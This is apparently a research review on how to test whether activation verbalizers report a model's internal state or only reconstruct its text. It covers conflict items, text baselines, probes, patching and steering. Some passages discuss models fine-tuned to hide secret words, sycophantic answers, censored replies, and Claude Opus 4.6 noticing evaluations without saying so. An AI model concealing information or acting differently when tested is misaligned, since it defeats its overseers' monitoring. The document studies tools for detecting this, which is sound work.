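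What a positive result means depends on which reader the test uses for comparison. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information much as Li and colleagues do, by comparison with an observer who has only the input and output texts, not the weights. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a model's report on itself to be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. This second standard is closer to what an auditor at an AI company needs, since the auditor usually has the weights and could use the same computing time to have another model read the transcript.

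A reader that sees only the text can answer some questions whose answer key comes from the activations, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own hidden states, which looked like evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the input's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers predicted one set of labels as well as the models did. For another set, they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

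A test needs an actual text reader to compare against, and its conclusion applies only to that reader. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares predictions of how stories continue made from activations with those made from text, and cuts the text at the exact character where it takes the activation. It describes this comparison as testing whether activations have an advantage over particular text predictors, not whether the text lacks the information.

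Comparing two scores can also hide what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love". It would predict parts of speech worse than the word alone, because most words are unambiguous, yet it would supply exactly what the word lacks. They therefore train one predictor on the baseline B together with the representation R, train another on B alone, and subtract:

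gain = Perf([B, R]) − Perf([B, 0])

A verbalizer could score below a text-only baseline and still provide information that the baseline misses. A researcher can test this by giving a reader both the text and the verbalizer's answer, then measuring the improvement over the text alone.

### Four ways to break the tie

A reader given only text can match a verbalizer if it has all of the input text x, the activation h is fully determined by x and the model's weights W, it knows what W contributes to h, and it can work out the rest. To separate state from text, a test can remove any one of these conditions.

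A researcher can hide earlier context by giving the verbalizer activations only from a passage that appears word for word in two different conversations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, used fragments such as "That means we only need to", which the target model wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a figure needed to solve it. A reader who sees only the fragment must give the same answer both times. But attention carries information about earlier words into the fragment's activations, so this design separates state only from nearby text, not from the full text.

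A researcher can go further by intervening on the activations, either patching in activations from another prompt or steering the model by adding a vector that represents some concept. Then h is no longer f(x, W), and even a reader with the whole transcript and the weights has no evidence of the change. But a patched activation still carries information about the words in its source prompt, and a verbalizer may treat a steering vector for "pirate" much as it would treat the word itself.

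A test that intervenes on a model's internal state also needs a comparison in which only the text changes. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had to detect whether they had been steered towards a concept. With only normal and steered trials, a model that detects anything unusual does as well as one that detects steering specifically. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept, and four open models often reported these as steering too. An equivalent test for verbalizers would introduce the same concept once by steering and once in words.

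A test can change the model's weights and keep the text the same by fine-tuning copies of one model to hold different secrets, then giving them identical input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with models trained to conceal the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". A verbalizer that reads only the text must give the same answer for all three, so text inversion can't explain correct answers that differ between models. This argument fails if the activations come from replies the models wrote themselves, because those replies may contain hints.

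The remaining option is to ask about a computation the reader can't easily repeat, such as the result of a long sum before the target model has written anything. The text contains everything needed for the answer, so the test separates state from text only if the reader lacks the skill or computing time to work it out. A verbalizer might also recover the numbers from the activations and do the sum in its own layers. Sums that the target model gets wrong are therefore especially useful, because recalculating them correctly won't give the target model's answer.

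### An invented example

All four designs are most informative when they produce conflict items, cases where the target model's state and the text reader's best guess imply different answers. The following example uses invented numbers to show why. Let s be the target model's belief about a yes-or-no question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let t be the text reader's answer. The verbalizer's task is to report s.

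| Belief (s) | Text reader's answer (t) | Chance that the verbalizer says "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |

The verbalizer is 95% accurate where s and t agree and 15% accurate where they conflict. On a benchmark where they agree nine times in ten, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 15% = 87%, which is lower than the 90% a text reader would score by always answering t.

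To measure what drives the answers, change one variable while holding the other fixed, and average the two differences:

- Effect of state: [(0.15 − 0.05) + (0.95 − 0.85)] / 2 = 0.10
- Effect of text: [(0.85 − 0.05) + (0.95 − 0.15)] / 2 = 0.80

The text therefore has eight times as much influence on the answers as the belief the verbalizer is supposed to report. The effect of the target model's state isn't zero, so a researcher could show that it is statistically significant with enough trials, but that would be a poor reason to trust the answers.

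The small effect can still be useful to someone who also has the text. Suppose the text reader answers "yes", and this answer is wrong about the target model's belief 10% of the time. Suppose also that the verbalizer outputs "no" with probability 0.15 when the belief is "no" and 0.05 when it is "yes". If the verbalizer outputs "no", the chance that the text reader is wrong rises from 10% to 25%. The method of Hewitt and colleagues would detect this kind of gain, but a comparison of overall accuracies would miss it.

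The example also shows why a test needs both kinds of conflict item. A verbalizer that always answered "no" would score 100% on items where the belief is "no" and the text suggests "yes", and would appear to read internal state well. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the same verbalizer would score 50%. Accuracy of 15% is well below that, which suggests the verbalizer is following the text rather than guessing.

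Song and colleagues ran an experiment of this form on models describing themselves. The hidden state was the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They set it at values from 0 to 2, had four models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence, and asked each model whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. If the researchers had tested only crazy sentences at high temperatures and factual ones at low temperatures, the models would have seemed able to report their temperature accurately.

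### Which controls to run

Several controls can supply the text reader's answer or show what else the verbalizer might be relying on.

| Control | What it receives with the question | What it suggests if it does as well as the verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Nothing | The question and the verbalizer's own knowledge are enough |
| Activations from another input | Real activations, but from the wrong text | The answer doesn't depend on this input |
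| Nearby text only | The words at the positions that supplied the activations | Recovering those words is enough |
| Full text | Everything the target model had read | An ordinary reader of the transcript could answer |
| Rebuilt text | The text an inverter recovers from the activations | The recoverable text is enough |
| Same model fine-tuned on text | The full text, after the same training as the verbalizer | The activations add nothing for someone who has the text and a copy of the model |

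Removing the activations is easy and can be informative. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles built on Qwen3, a Chinese model, about subjects that Qwen3 refuses to discuss or lies about. On some of these, the oracle revealed more with no activations than with real ones, apparently because its training had weakened the model's censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, recommends this control as a standard check.

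However, an oracle that expects activations may behave oddly without them. Replacing them with activations from another input avoids this problem because the prompt keeps its usual form. Bauer and colleagues call this a swap test and check whether the answer changes when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. An answer that stays the same probably came from the question or the verbalizer's own knowledge. But a text inverter would easily pass the test, since a different context has different words.

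The result of a test against text inversion depends heavily on how much the text-only reader sees. Jakkli and colleagues asked why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. A language model that saw only the words at the probed positions answered none of 181 questions correctly, but it answered 51 correctly when it also saw the user's prompt. It never saw all the reasoning between the prompt and those positions, so a reader with the full text might have done better.

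The number of activations an oracle receives also affects whether it beats a baseline that reads the text. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues scored answers from Qwen3-8B's oracle out of 5. The oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last activation, 1.94 with the last 20 and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself, reading the full text, did about as well as the oracle with 20 activations.

Even where the oracle does better than the ordinary reader, it has an advantage unrelated to activations, because only the oracle was trained to answer questions. The advantage remains if a model without this training answers from rebuilt text. The fairest comparison is with a copy of the same model given the same training on text instead of activations, like the one Li and colleagues used to answer from rebuilt text.

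Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's objective but gave it all the text in the context window up to that point instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about it to present it as strong evidence.

Even if the finding held, it wouldn't show that the oracle works by text inversion, because both models could be reading internal state. The text-trained model starts as a copy of the target model, so it computes much the same activations while it reads and may learn to report on them. Bauer and colleagues think that if the two matched on every task, oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, and for auditing different models. For monitoring, they would be no more useful than the text-trained model,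 which anyone with the transcript could use instead.

The exception for different models applies, for example, when fine-tuning has given the target model a secret. A text-trained copy of the original model never computes the altered activations, so an oracle that receives them could have a real advantage, even over a reader with the full transcript.

### Interpreting a failure

When a verbalizer fails on conflict items, the activations may have lacked the information, or the verbalizer may have been unable to report it. A linear probe helps distinguish these cases. It is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, plus a constant (w·h + b), and outputs "yes" if the result is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on activations with known answers. If the probe then succeeds on new activations where the verbalizer fails, those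 activations contained the information.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used linear probes to diagnose a failure in activation oracles. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word in 94% of cases, but oracles trained on activations from a model hiding that same word named it in only 35%. The probes could still detect the word inside these oracles, so it had reached them, but they often failed to turn it into an answer. Without the probes, the low score could have been mistaken for evidence that the activations didn't contain the word.

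A probe can also be accurate without detecting the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes on the target models' own activations were almost perfectly accurate, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the secret. But the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could have learned to recognize each model by some other trace of its training. It would be more convincing to test the probe on a model that was trained separately to hide the same word and wasn't used to train the probe.

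Jakkli and colleagues compared an oracle with a probe at detecting answers that the target model had changed to please the user. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle's AUC was 0.60 and the probe's was 0.77. However, the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples, some of which it may have memorized, so the gap is weak evidence that the oracle missed something.

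Some failures occur because the verbalizer's threshold for answering "Yes" is too high. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On another test, of answers shaped to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. It tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, but not high enough to produce that answer.

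If the probe fails too, the activation may not contain the answer, or may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. A more powerful probe might find it, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available for estimating how much information is present. But a powerful enough probe could recover the text and work out the answer itself, which is what the test is meant to rule out in the verbalizer. A linear probe is too simple to do much reasoning, although it can still detect a word or topic from the input. Its success therefore shows that the answer was easy to read from the activation, but the conflict items are still needed to show whether that answer follows the state or the text.

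## Does the verbalizer notice when the same words follow a different history?

A test can keep the words at the probed positions the same and change only the text before them. The target model processes the same fragment s after two different histories, a and b, and the verbalizer receives the activations over the fragment, h_a or h_b. If the verbalizer's answers differ and each is right for its history, it must be using something in the activations besides the fragment's words.

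### Problems with a missing fact

Jakkli and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-32B, using the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for it. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, 25 and 10 metres. The incomplete version gives only the floor area, 250 square metres, which fits many shapes. Qwen's responses to the incomplete versions are visibly confused. The researchers took 54 neutral fragments from its responses, such as "No, because it's a", that don't show whether the problem was complete. They probed the activations over such fragments in three conditions.

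| Condition | What the target model had read | Words at the probed positions | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete problem and its own working | Its own | 59% |
| B | Incomplete problem and its own confused working | Its own | 78% |
| C | Incomplete problem and its own confused working | Copied in from condition A | 57% |

Conditions A and C share the same words, so any difference between them would have to come from the history. The oracle gave the same verdict on 53 of the 54 fragments. The percentages correspond to 32 reports of missing information when the problem was complete and 31 when it was incomplete, so the one verdict that changed went in the wrong direction. The oracle also never named the missing fact, although the summary at the top of the researchers' post lists one success in 54.

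The 59% in condition A is a false-alarm rate, since nothing was missing there. If half of the problems an auditor looks at are incomplete, then with the copied words, the chance that a problem is incomplete after a warning from the oracle is 57/(57 + 59), or 49%, so the warning is useless. With the model's own words, the chance is 78/(78 + 59), or 57%, which is only a little better. The abstract of the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, omits the 59% and reports that the oracle was at or near chance and could not identify what the model was confused about. The two accounts are consistent, because an oracle that raises the alarm equally often with and without a gap is at chance.

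This result is evidence against state reading, but it doesn't look like text inversion of the earlier context either. In condition C, the target model's confused working comes before the copied fragment, so an oracle that recovered even a sentence or two of that working should often have distinguished C from A. This oracle apparently relied on the words of the fragment, or gave much the same answer whatever it received.

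### Why did the model write "Wait"?

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with a word like "Wait" and go back over a step. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether the oracle could identify what had prompted such a turn from the activations around it. They had Qwen3-32B write 2,000 pieces of reasoning about arithmetic problems, and a language model flagged 2,300 turns. They selected for turns whose cause wasn't obvious from the preceding text. In one, Qwen gets a result of −4006 and then goes back to verify the last step again.

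The oracle received activations from the five tokens before the turn, from the "Wait" and the full stop before it, or from both groups. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model was missing information, whether it was uncertain, and whether it was considering alternatives, and asked for specifics in each case.

About 10% of the answers (230) were both correct and specific. In a sample of 77 probes from a wider range of subjects, a judge classed 49% of the oracle's responses as vague or generic, such as saying that the model is uncertain about its calculations. Other answers got the gist right but the details wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". That is about what you'd expect if it had recovered the text only roughly and guessed the rest.

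The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. About 100 answers, or 5% of the turns, remained.

The filter can let lucky guesses through, so the oracle may not have read all of this 5% from the target model's state. Suppose an oracle and a text reader guess independently and each explain 10% of the turns correctly. Removing the turns the reader also explained would leave the oracle with 9% of all turns, though neither had read any state. In the actual study, the filter removed more than half of the oracle's successes, so the two were far from independent, but some of the remaining 100 may still be lucky guesses. Putting a second text reader through the same filter would show how many to expect.

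The comparison with the two text baselines (0 of 181 cases correct from the probed words alone, 51 with the user's problem added) has a similar weakness. Jakkli and colleagues write that the oracle outperformed both. That can't be true of a random sample of turns, because at a success rate of 10% the oracle would have got only about 18 of 181 right, fewer than the second baseline. The 181 cases were presumably chosen mostly from the oracle's own successes, and if so, it was bound to outperform the baselines. The second baseline is more useful as a measure of how easy the cases were, because the problem and a word or two of the reasoning were enough to explain 28% of them.

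In a multiple-choice version, the oracle picked from four descriptions of what was happening at the turn. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same words, such as a full stop and "Wait". But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The language model also did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, despite having so little text to go on, which suggests that the options themselves contained clues.

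### Editing the reasoning before the same word

In a more direct test, the researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen turned back, and put a different mistake into the earlier reasoning. They left the words at the probed positions unchanged. If the oracle was reading Qwen's reason for turning back, its answer should change to match the new reason. Many of the edits failed because Qwen no longer turned back, or did so for an unrelated reason. The results below are for 15 edited pieces of reasoning in mathematics, logic and physics.

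| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Stayed the same | 5 |
| Changed, but to a wrong reason | 2 |

In one of the successful cases, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original reasoning, it used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle described a model exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, Qwen checked only the last digit and noted that this tests only the units. The oracle then described the model as uncertain about the result beyond the last digit. The probed tokens in both versions were a full stop and "Wait".

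This result is less impressive than it looks because the text just before the probe mentions the units digit. In all eight successful cases, the oracle's new answer repeated a keyword from immediately before the probed words. An oracle that recovered the last few words of the text and turned them into a reason would have done the same.

But an oracle that was reading the model's state might also repeat nearby words. When a model stops to check something, it is usually checking what it has just written, and Jakkli and colleagues concede that restating a nearby word may be the easiest way to explain the turn correctly. Their edits changed the nearby text and the reason together, so the eight successes could have come from reading either one. A better test would put the new mistake a few hundred tokens earlier and keep everything after it the same, perhaps with an irrelevant keyword close to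 the probe. An oracle that relied on nearby words would then tend to pick the irrelevant keyword.

### AObench and its sensitivity test

Bauer and colleagues use the same-words design in one of the eleven tests in AObench, their benchmark for activation oracles. The activation-sensitivity test, also called "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives an oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. They retrained the oracle for Qwen3-8B with new questions, more layers, reasoning written by Qwen itself and a stronger injection of the activations, and report a significant improvement on this test. The chance-adjusted score over the whole benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310.

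That improvement suggests that the near-total insensitivity in the missing-information test was partly a fault of one oracle's training. However, the sensitivity test rewards answers that differ, whether or not they are right. An oracle that always described the model as uncertain about its calculations would fail. One that invented a new detail for each context could pass. The retrained oracles are less vague (their specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205), so some of the gain in sensitivity could come from a greater willingness to commit to details. A stricter score would compare each answer with both histories:

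match(answer_a, a) + match(answer_b, b) − match(answer_a, b) − match(answer_b, a)

An oracle that ignored the history would score 0, and one whose answers varied at random would score 0 on average. Only answers that fit their own history better than the other history would raise the score.

AObench also has a version of the missing-information test, but its results are harder to interpret. It uses questions where the target model lacks a key fact but doesn't recognize the gap, and the oracle is supposed to detect it. If the target model hasn't noticed the gap at all, a direct translator would report no gap and be marked wrong, while a text inverter that recovered the question and analyzed it more thoroughly than the target model did would be marked right. The test measures state reading only if the target model represents the gap internally without mentioning it.

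On backtracking, Bauer and colleagues reply that the oracle was given too few activations. The reason a model backtracks may be spread over dozens of tokens, which would explain why their original oracle outscored a reader of the full text only with 50 activations, when its score had risen from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5. They also found that invented details declined roughly linearly as they supplied more activations. Their objection to drawing conclusions from the activations of one "Wait" is fair.

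But more positions also bring more text. Fifty tokens of reasoning before a turn will often contain the step that the model is about to question, so a text inverter would improve too. The backtracking score can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't compare two histories in which those fifty tokens are identical and the cause of the turn is further back.

### When the answer doesn't change

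The verbalizer's answer may stay the same only because the probed activations don't contain the state. A model can attend to earlier positions, so if it has detected a gap in a problem, it doesn't have to copy that information into the activations at every later token. It can retrieve the information from the earlier position when needed, and it may not need it while processing a fragment like "No, because it's a".

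Copying the fragment into the incomplete problem adds to this worry. In condition C, Qwen was reading words it had written for a solvable problem, and those words may have shifted its state at the positions the researchers examined. A linear probe trained on some of the problem pairs and tested on others could check whether the activations still distinguished the two histories. Jakkli and colleagues describe a probe in their test of answers shaped to please the user, but not in this test.

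They also compared verdicts rather than probabilities. If the oracle's probability of reporting missing information rose from 0.55 to 0.70 after the incomplete problem, the verdict would stay the same even though the oracle had detected a difference. Bauer and colleagues explain poor accuracy elsewhere by saying that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No", but that doesn't fit a false-alarm rate of 59%. Their remedy, scoring the probabilities, would still work here.

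The wording of the question put to the oracle can matter even more. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. Driving is right because the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then took activations from 16 runs where Qwen said to walk, including activations from the recommendation itself, and gave them to the released oracle, varying only the question it was asked.

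| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

With the first question, the oracle missed the answer 14 times even though it was in the probed text. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, unless the same wording succeeds where the answer is certainly present. For the missing-information test, this check would probe Qwen just after it has written that it needs the pool's width. If the oracle failed there too, the problem would lie in the question or in the oracle's ability to answer it.

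### Earlier words in later activations

Success also has a rival explanation, which is harder to rule out. Attention carries earlier words forward, so a verbalizer could recover enough of each history from the activations over s to tell the two apart, then infer its answer from the recovered text as a reader would. In the pool example, an oracle that recovered "floor area of 250 square metres" could infer on its own that the dimensions were missing. It could get all 54 fragments right without reading anything about Qwen's confusion.

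In principle, an activation always contains enough information to distinguish different histories. Besides their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues searched for two prompts with the same last-token activation in billions of comparisons on six models and found none. A verbalizer can't use every tiny difference between vectors, but there is direct evidence that the oracle recovers earlier words. Jakkli and colleagues had it predict the tokens before and after a stretch of reasoning, and compared it with a language model that saw the words of that stretch. They scored the predictions by F1, which measures overlap with the correct tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. On the following tokens, the oracle scored 0.38 and the language model 0.30. The gap was much larger on the preceding tokens, which the design tries to hide, where the oracle scored 0.45 and the language model 0.20.

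Jo tried to rule out text recovery in the car wash experiment by checking which words were nearby. Just before Qwen committed itself to a recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 usable probes on unrelated texts, where it usually answered "drive". The presence of "walk" in the probed tokens didn't explain this difference. Of the five-token spans probed, eight contained a form of "drive" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" for five of those eight. The wider context did have some influence, since the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases when only "walk" occurred within 25 tokens. But most probes had both words nearby, and for these the majority answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts.

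The evidence doesn't fully support Jo's conclusion that text recovery can't account for the answers. It rules out an oracle that repeats whichever option appears in the probed tokens, but the oracle could still be recovering the user's question and answering it. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B nearly always answers this question with "walk". The unrelated prompts, about things like philosophy and recipes, can't control for that because they don't contain the question.

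Qwen ended up recommending the car in six of the 22 runs, but in five of those six the oracle still answered "walk" just before the recommendation. Jo suggests that Qwen defaults to walking and switches late. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the oracle were answering the question itself rather than reading Qwen's activations. Asking an ordinary Qwen3-8B to predict the model's answer from the question and the reasoning so far would have been a better baseline than the unrelated prompts.

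### A control for the whole history

To close this gap, the text reader needs both the history and the fragment as input, because attention could have carried information forward from either. The test is whether the verbalizer can distinguish h_a from h_b in cases where a good reader of a + s and b + s cannot match the answers to their histories. As in other comparisons with text, the fairest reader is a copy of the same model with the same training on questions.

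Most of the existing items would fail this requirement. Anyone who reads both versions of the pool problem can see which one is incomplete and can expect a model working on it to be confused. A human simulator would therefore pass a perfect version of the missing-information test by reading the incomplete problem and reporting that something was missing.

Better candidates come from reasoning whose text doesn't show what drives it. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks about written reasoning on which language models with optimized prompts, and human reviewers, often do no better than chance. If a verbalizer succeeded on such items while receiving only a fragment common to both histories, recovering the earlier text would not be enough to explain its success, at least if it read that text no better than those models and reviewers. A verbalizer that reported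 what people would conclude should also do badly, because the human reviewers did.

Researchers would need to choose these items by type and confirm on fresh examples that the reader fails. Keeping only the individual items that one reader happened to miss would repeat the problem with the backtracking filter. To interpret a failure, researchers would also need a linear probe that succeeds on the shared fragment. There is little sign so far that oracles would do better than such a probe. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a set of hard tasks about written reasoning, the oracles could match linear probes but never significantly exceeded them.

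A control that takes less work is to rebuild the text from the same activations over the fragment and have a reader answer from that text. The inverter in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* is suitable because it doesn't receive the question as input. If the reader can tell the two histories apart from the rebuilt text, text inversion could explain the verbalizer's success. If not, the verbalizer is using information that this inverter missed, which might be the target model's state or might be words that a better inverter would recover.

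## What do patching and steering the activations show?

Patching and steering change the target model's activations but not its input text, so someone who reads only that text can't detect the change.

### A patching test in three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with two short prompts. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris", then in a separate run reads "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

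To test a verbalizer, a researcher could give it activations from the third run and ask which city the model is about to name. If the researcher gives it the same vector they just patched in, that vector comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so a text inverter would also answer "Paris". That answer would show only that the verbalizer uses the activation it is given. In a stricter test, the researcher would patch one component at an early layer and leave the rest of the Colosseum prompt intact. The verbalizer would then get activations from a later layer and a different position, after the model has computed with the change.

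The researcher also has to check what the target model outputs, because the correct answer for the verbalizer depends on it.

| Model's output after the patch | Verbalizer's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | The verbalizer followed the change, or found traces of the Eiffel Tower prompt |
| Paris | Rome | It relied on the Colosseum text, or couldn't report the change |
| Rome | Paris | It described patched-in material that didn't affect the model's answer |
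| Rome | Rome | The patch had no visible effect, so the test is uninformative |

Patches often fail to change a model's answer as intended. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change whether a model carries a one in column arithmetic. The patch replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the calculation with those from a matched problem with the opposite carry. In 64 pairs of problems, the model never produced the complete answer that matched the new carry. A verbalizer that reported the new carry would probably have been wrong about these runs, but it would have passed a test that checked its report only against the patch.

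### Changing the state without importing words

If the model and the verbalizer both switch to "Paris" after patching, the verbalizer could still be naming Paris from its own knowledge. The patched activation still encodes the words "Eiffel Tower", and attention can move some of that information to the position the verbalizer reads.

A finer kind of patch could avoid this problem. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) patches individual attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step in parallel. A head forms a query q at the current position, compares it with a key k at each earlier position, and brings in a weighted mix of the values v found there. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation is:

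output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q·kⱼ) vⱼ

Replacing an attention head's output brings in content from the donor prompt, which supplies the activation. Replacing only the query changes which tokens the head attends to, but the content it outputs still comes from the current prompt.

For example, suppose the prompt is "Anna has the red key and Ben has the blue key. Anna's key is". A researcher could patch in queries from a version that ends with "Ben's key is", probably at several heads. If the model then outputs "blue", a verbalizer that reads the model's state should also answer "blue", while a text inverter should answer "red". Both colours are in the prompt, so the verbalizer couldn't get the answer by noticing a word that doesn't appear there.

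A human simulator should also answer "red", because a person who read the prompt would. But the test could fail to expose the simulator if the patch also changed the target model's representation of what a reader would conclude.

### Random vectors, matched donors and unnatural activations

Any large disturbance can change a model's output, and an altered activation may cause the verbalizer to give an odd answer. Repeating the intervention with random vectors of the same length shows how much of either effect comes from disturbance alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control when steering a model from one language to another. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction under test (the typical cosine is about 1/√2048, or 0.02), so it has almost no component along that direction.

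Random vectors don't control for the donor's wording. In *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check steps of reasoning, the effect of a patch depended on whether the donor activation came from a correct or an erroneous step. But correct and erroneous steps may use different words. Comparison with a placebo that used donors of the same label supported an effect beyond the tested wording difference in six of eight eligible models. Other surface features could still have contributed. For a verbalizer, the donor should share as many words as possible with the current prompt but differ in state, as in the example with the keys.

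*RouteVerify* also warns that patching can produce activations unlike any that arise naturally, and a verbalizer's answers about these may mean little. Checking whether a patched activation's direction is much further from those of its nearest natural neighbours than theirs are from one another is better than checking its length. The oracle receives only an activation's direction, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, and NLAs also normalize the length.

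### The closest published experiments

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run a cross-prompt patching test of this kind on a verbalizer that writes free text. The closest test is in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which swaps activations and checks whether the ranking of a fixed list of concepts changes. A text inverter's ranking would also change, because the new source prompt has different words. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) doesn't use a verbalizer, but uses patching to test the explanations that models write for their own answers.

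In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict what a patch will do. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, and patched in activations from "Rome is the capital of". They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, the explainer, to predict whether the original model's output would change, and to what. The explainer received the prompt, the vector, and the layers and token where the vector would go. The explainer's training labels are better than those used for most verbalizers because they record what the target model did after an intervention.

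| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Outcomes predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the vector | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |

Li, Guo and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals, but more than half of that lead must come from something other than the vector, perhaps from knowing how Qwen tends to answer such prompts. The vector adds only about four points, and Qwen without it still did better than Llama with it. The pattern was the same with Llama as the target model. Llama scored 48.6% with the vector and 45.2% without it, and Qwen scored 41.7%.

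### A pirate vector at low strength

Steering has produced more direct evidence about verbalizers. Jakkli and colleagues steered a Qwen3 model with a vector for the concept "pirate", at strengths from 0 to 1. At each strength, they asked an activation oracle five questions, including what the model was thinking about and whether it was behaving strangely.

At strength 0.15, the model's text was almost the same as without steering. A language model that read only the text found no change, but the oracle detected the shift. By 0.5, the text was entirely in pirate style. At 1.0, the model wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle returned empty answers.

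Inverting the model's text can't explain the result at strength 0.15, because the text contained nothing about pirates. But the oracle may just have decoded the vector that the researchers added. The model's output barely changed at that strength, so it doesn't show that the model was using the pirate concept. This could be the third case in the patching table, where the verbalizer describes material that didn't affect the model's answer.

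Verbalizers seem able to read vectors that no text has produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on vectors composed from the activations of words in an analogy, which should point to the missing word. At the best-suited token position, between 80% and 87% of explanations named that word. The rate rose to between 91% and 95% among explanations that mentioned neither of two input words, so the verbalizer wasn't just moving from an input word to a related one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model for a similar task, completing the phrase "The target concept is:" from an injected direction.

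This ability helps identify what a vector represents, but it also lets the verbalizer give the expected answer in a steering test without reading anything the target model has computed.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering in a larger study of whether NLA explanations reveal when Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but hasn't written so. Because nobody can observe this suspicion directly, the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower it and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

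The explanations for each transcript came from 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and a grader counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to an evaluation. Under this rule, a low error rate per explanation can produce a high error rate per transcript. If 1% of explanations mentioned a test by mistake, and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% of transcripts would count as aware from errors alone. The real error rate seems much lower, because only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work counted as aware.

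| Manipulation | What it changes | Awareness measured by the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | The text | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, 7 of which showed no written awareness |
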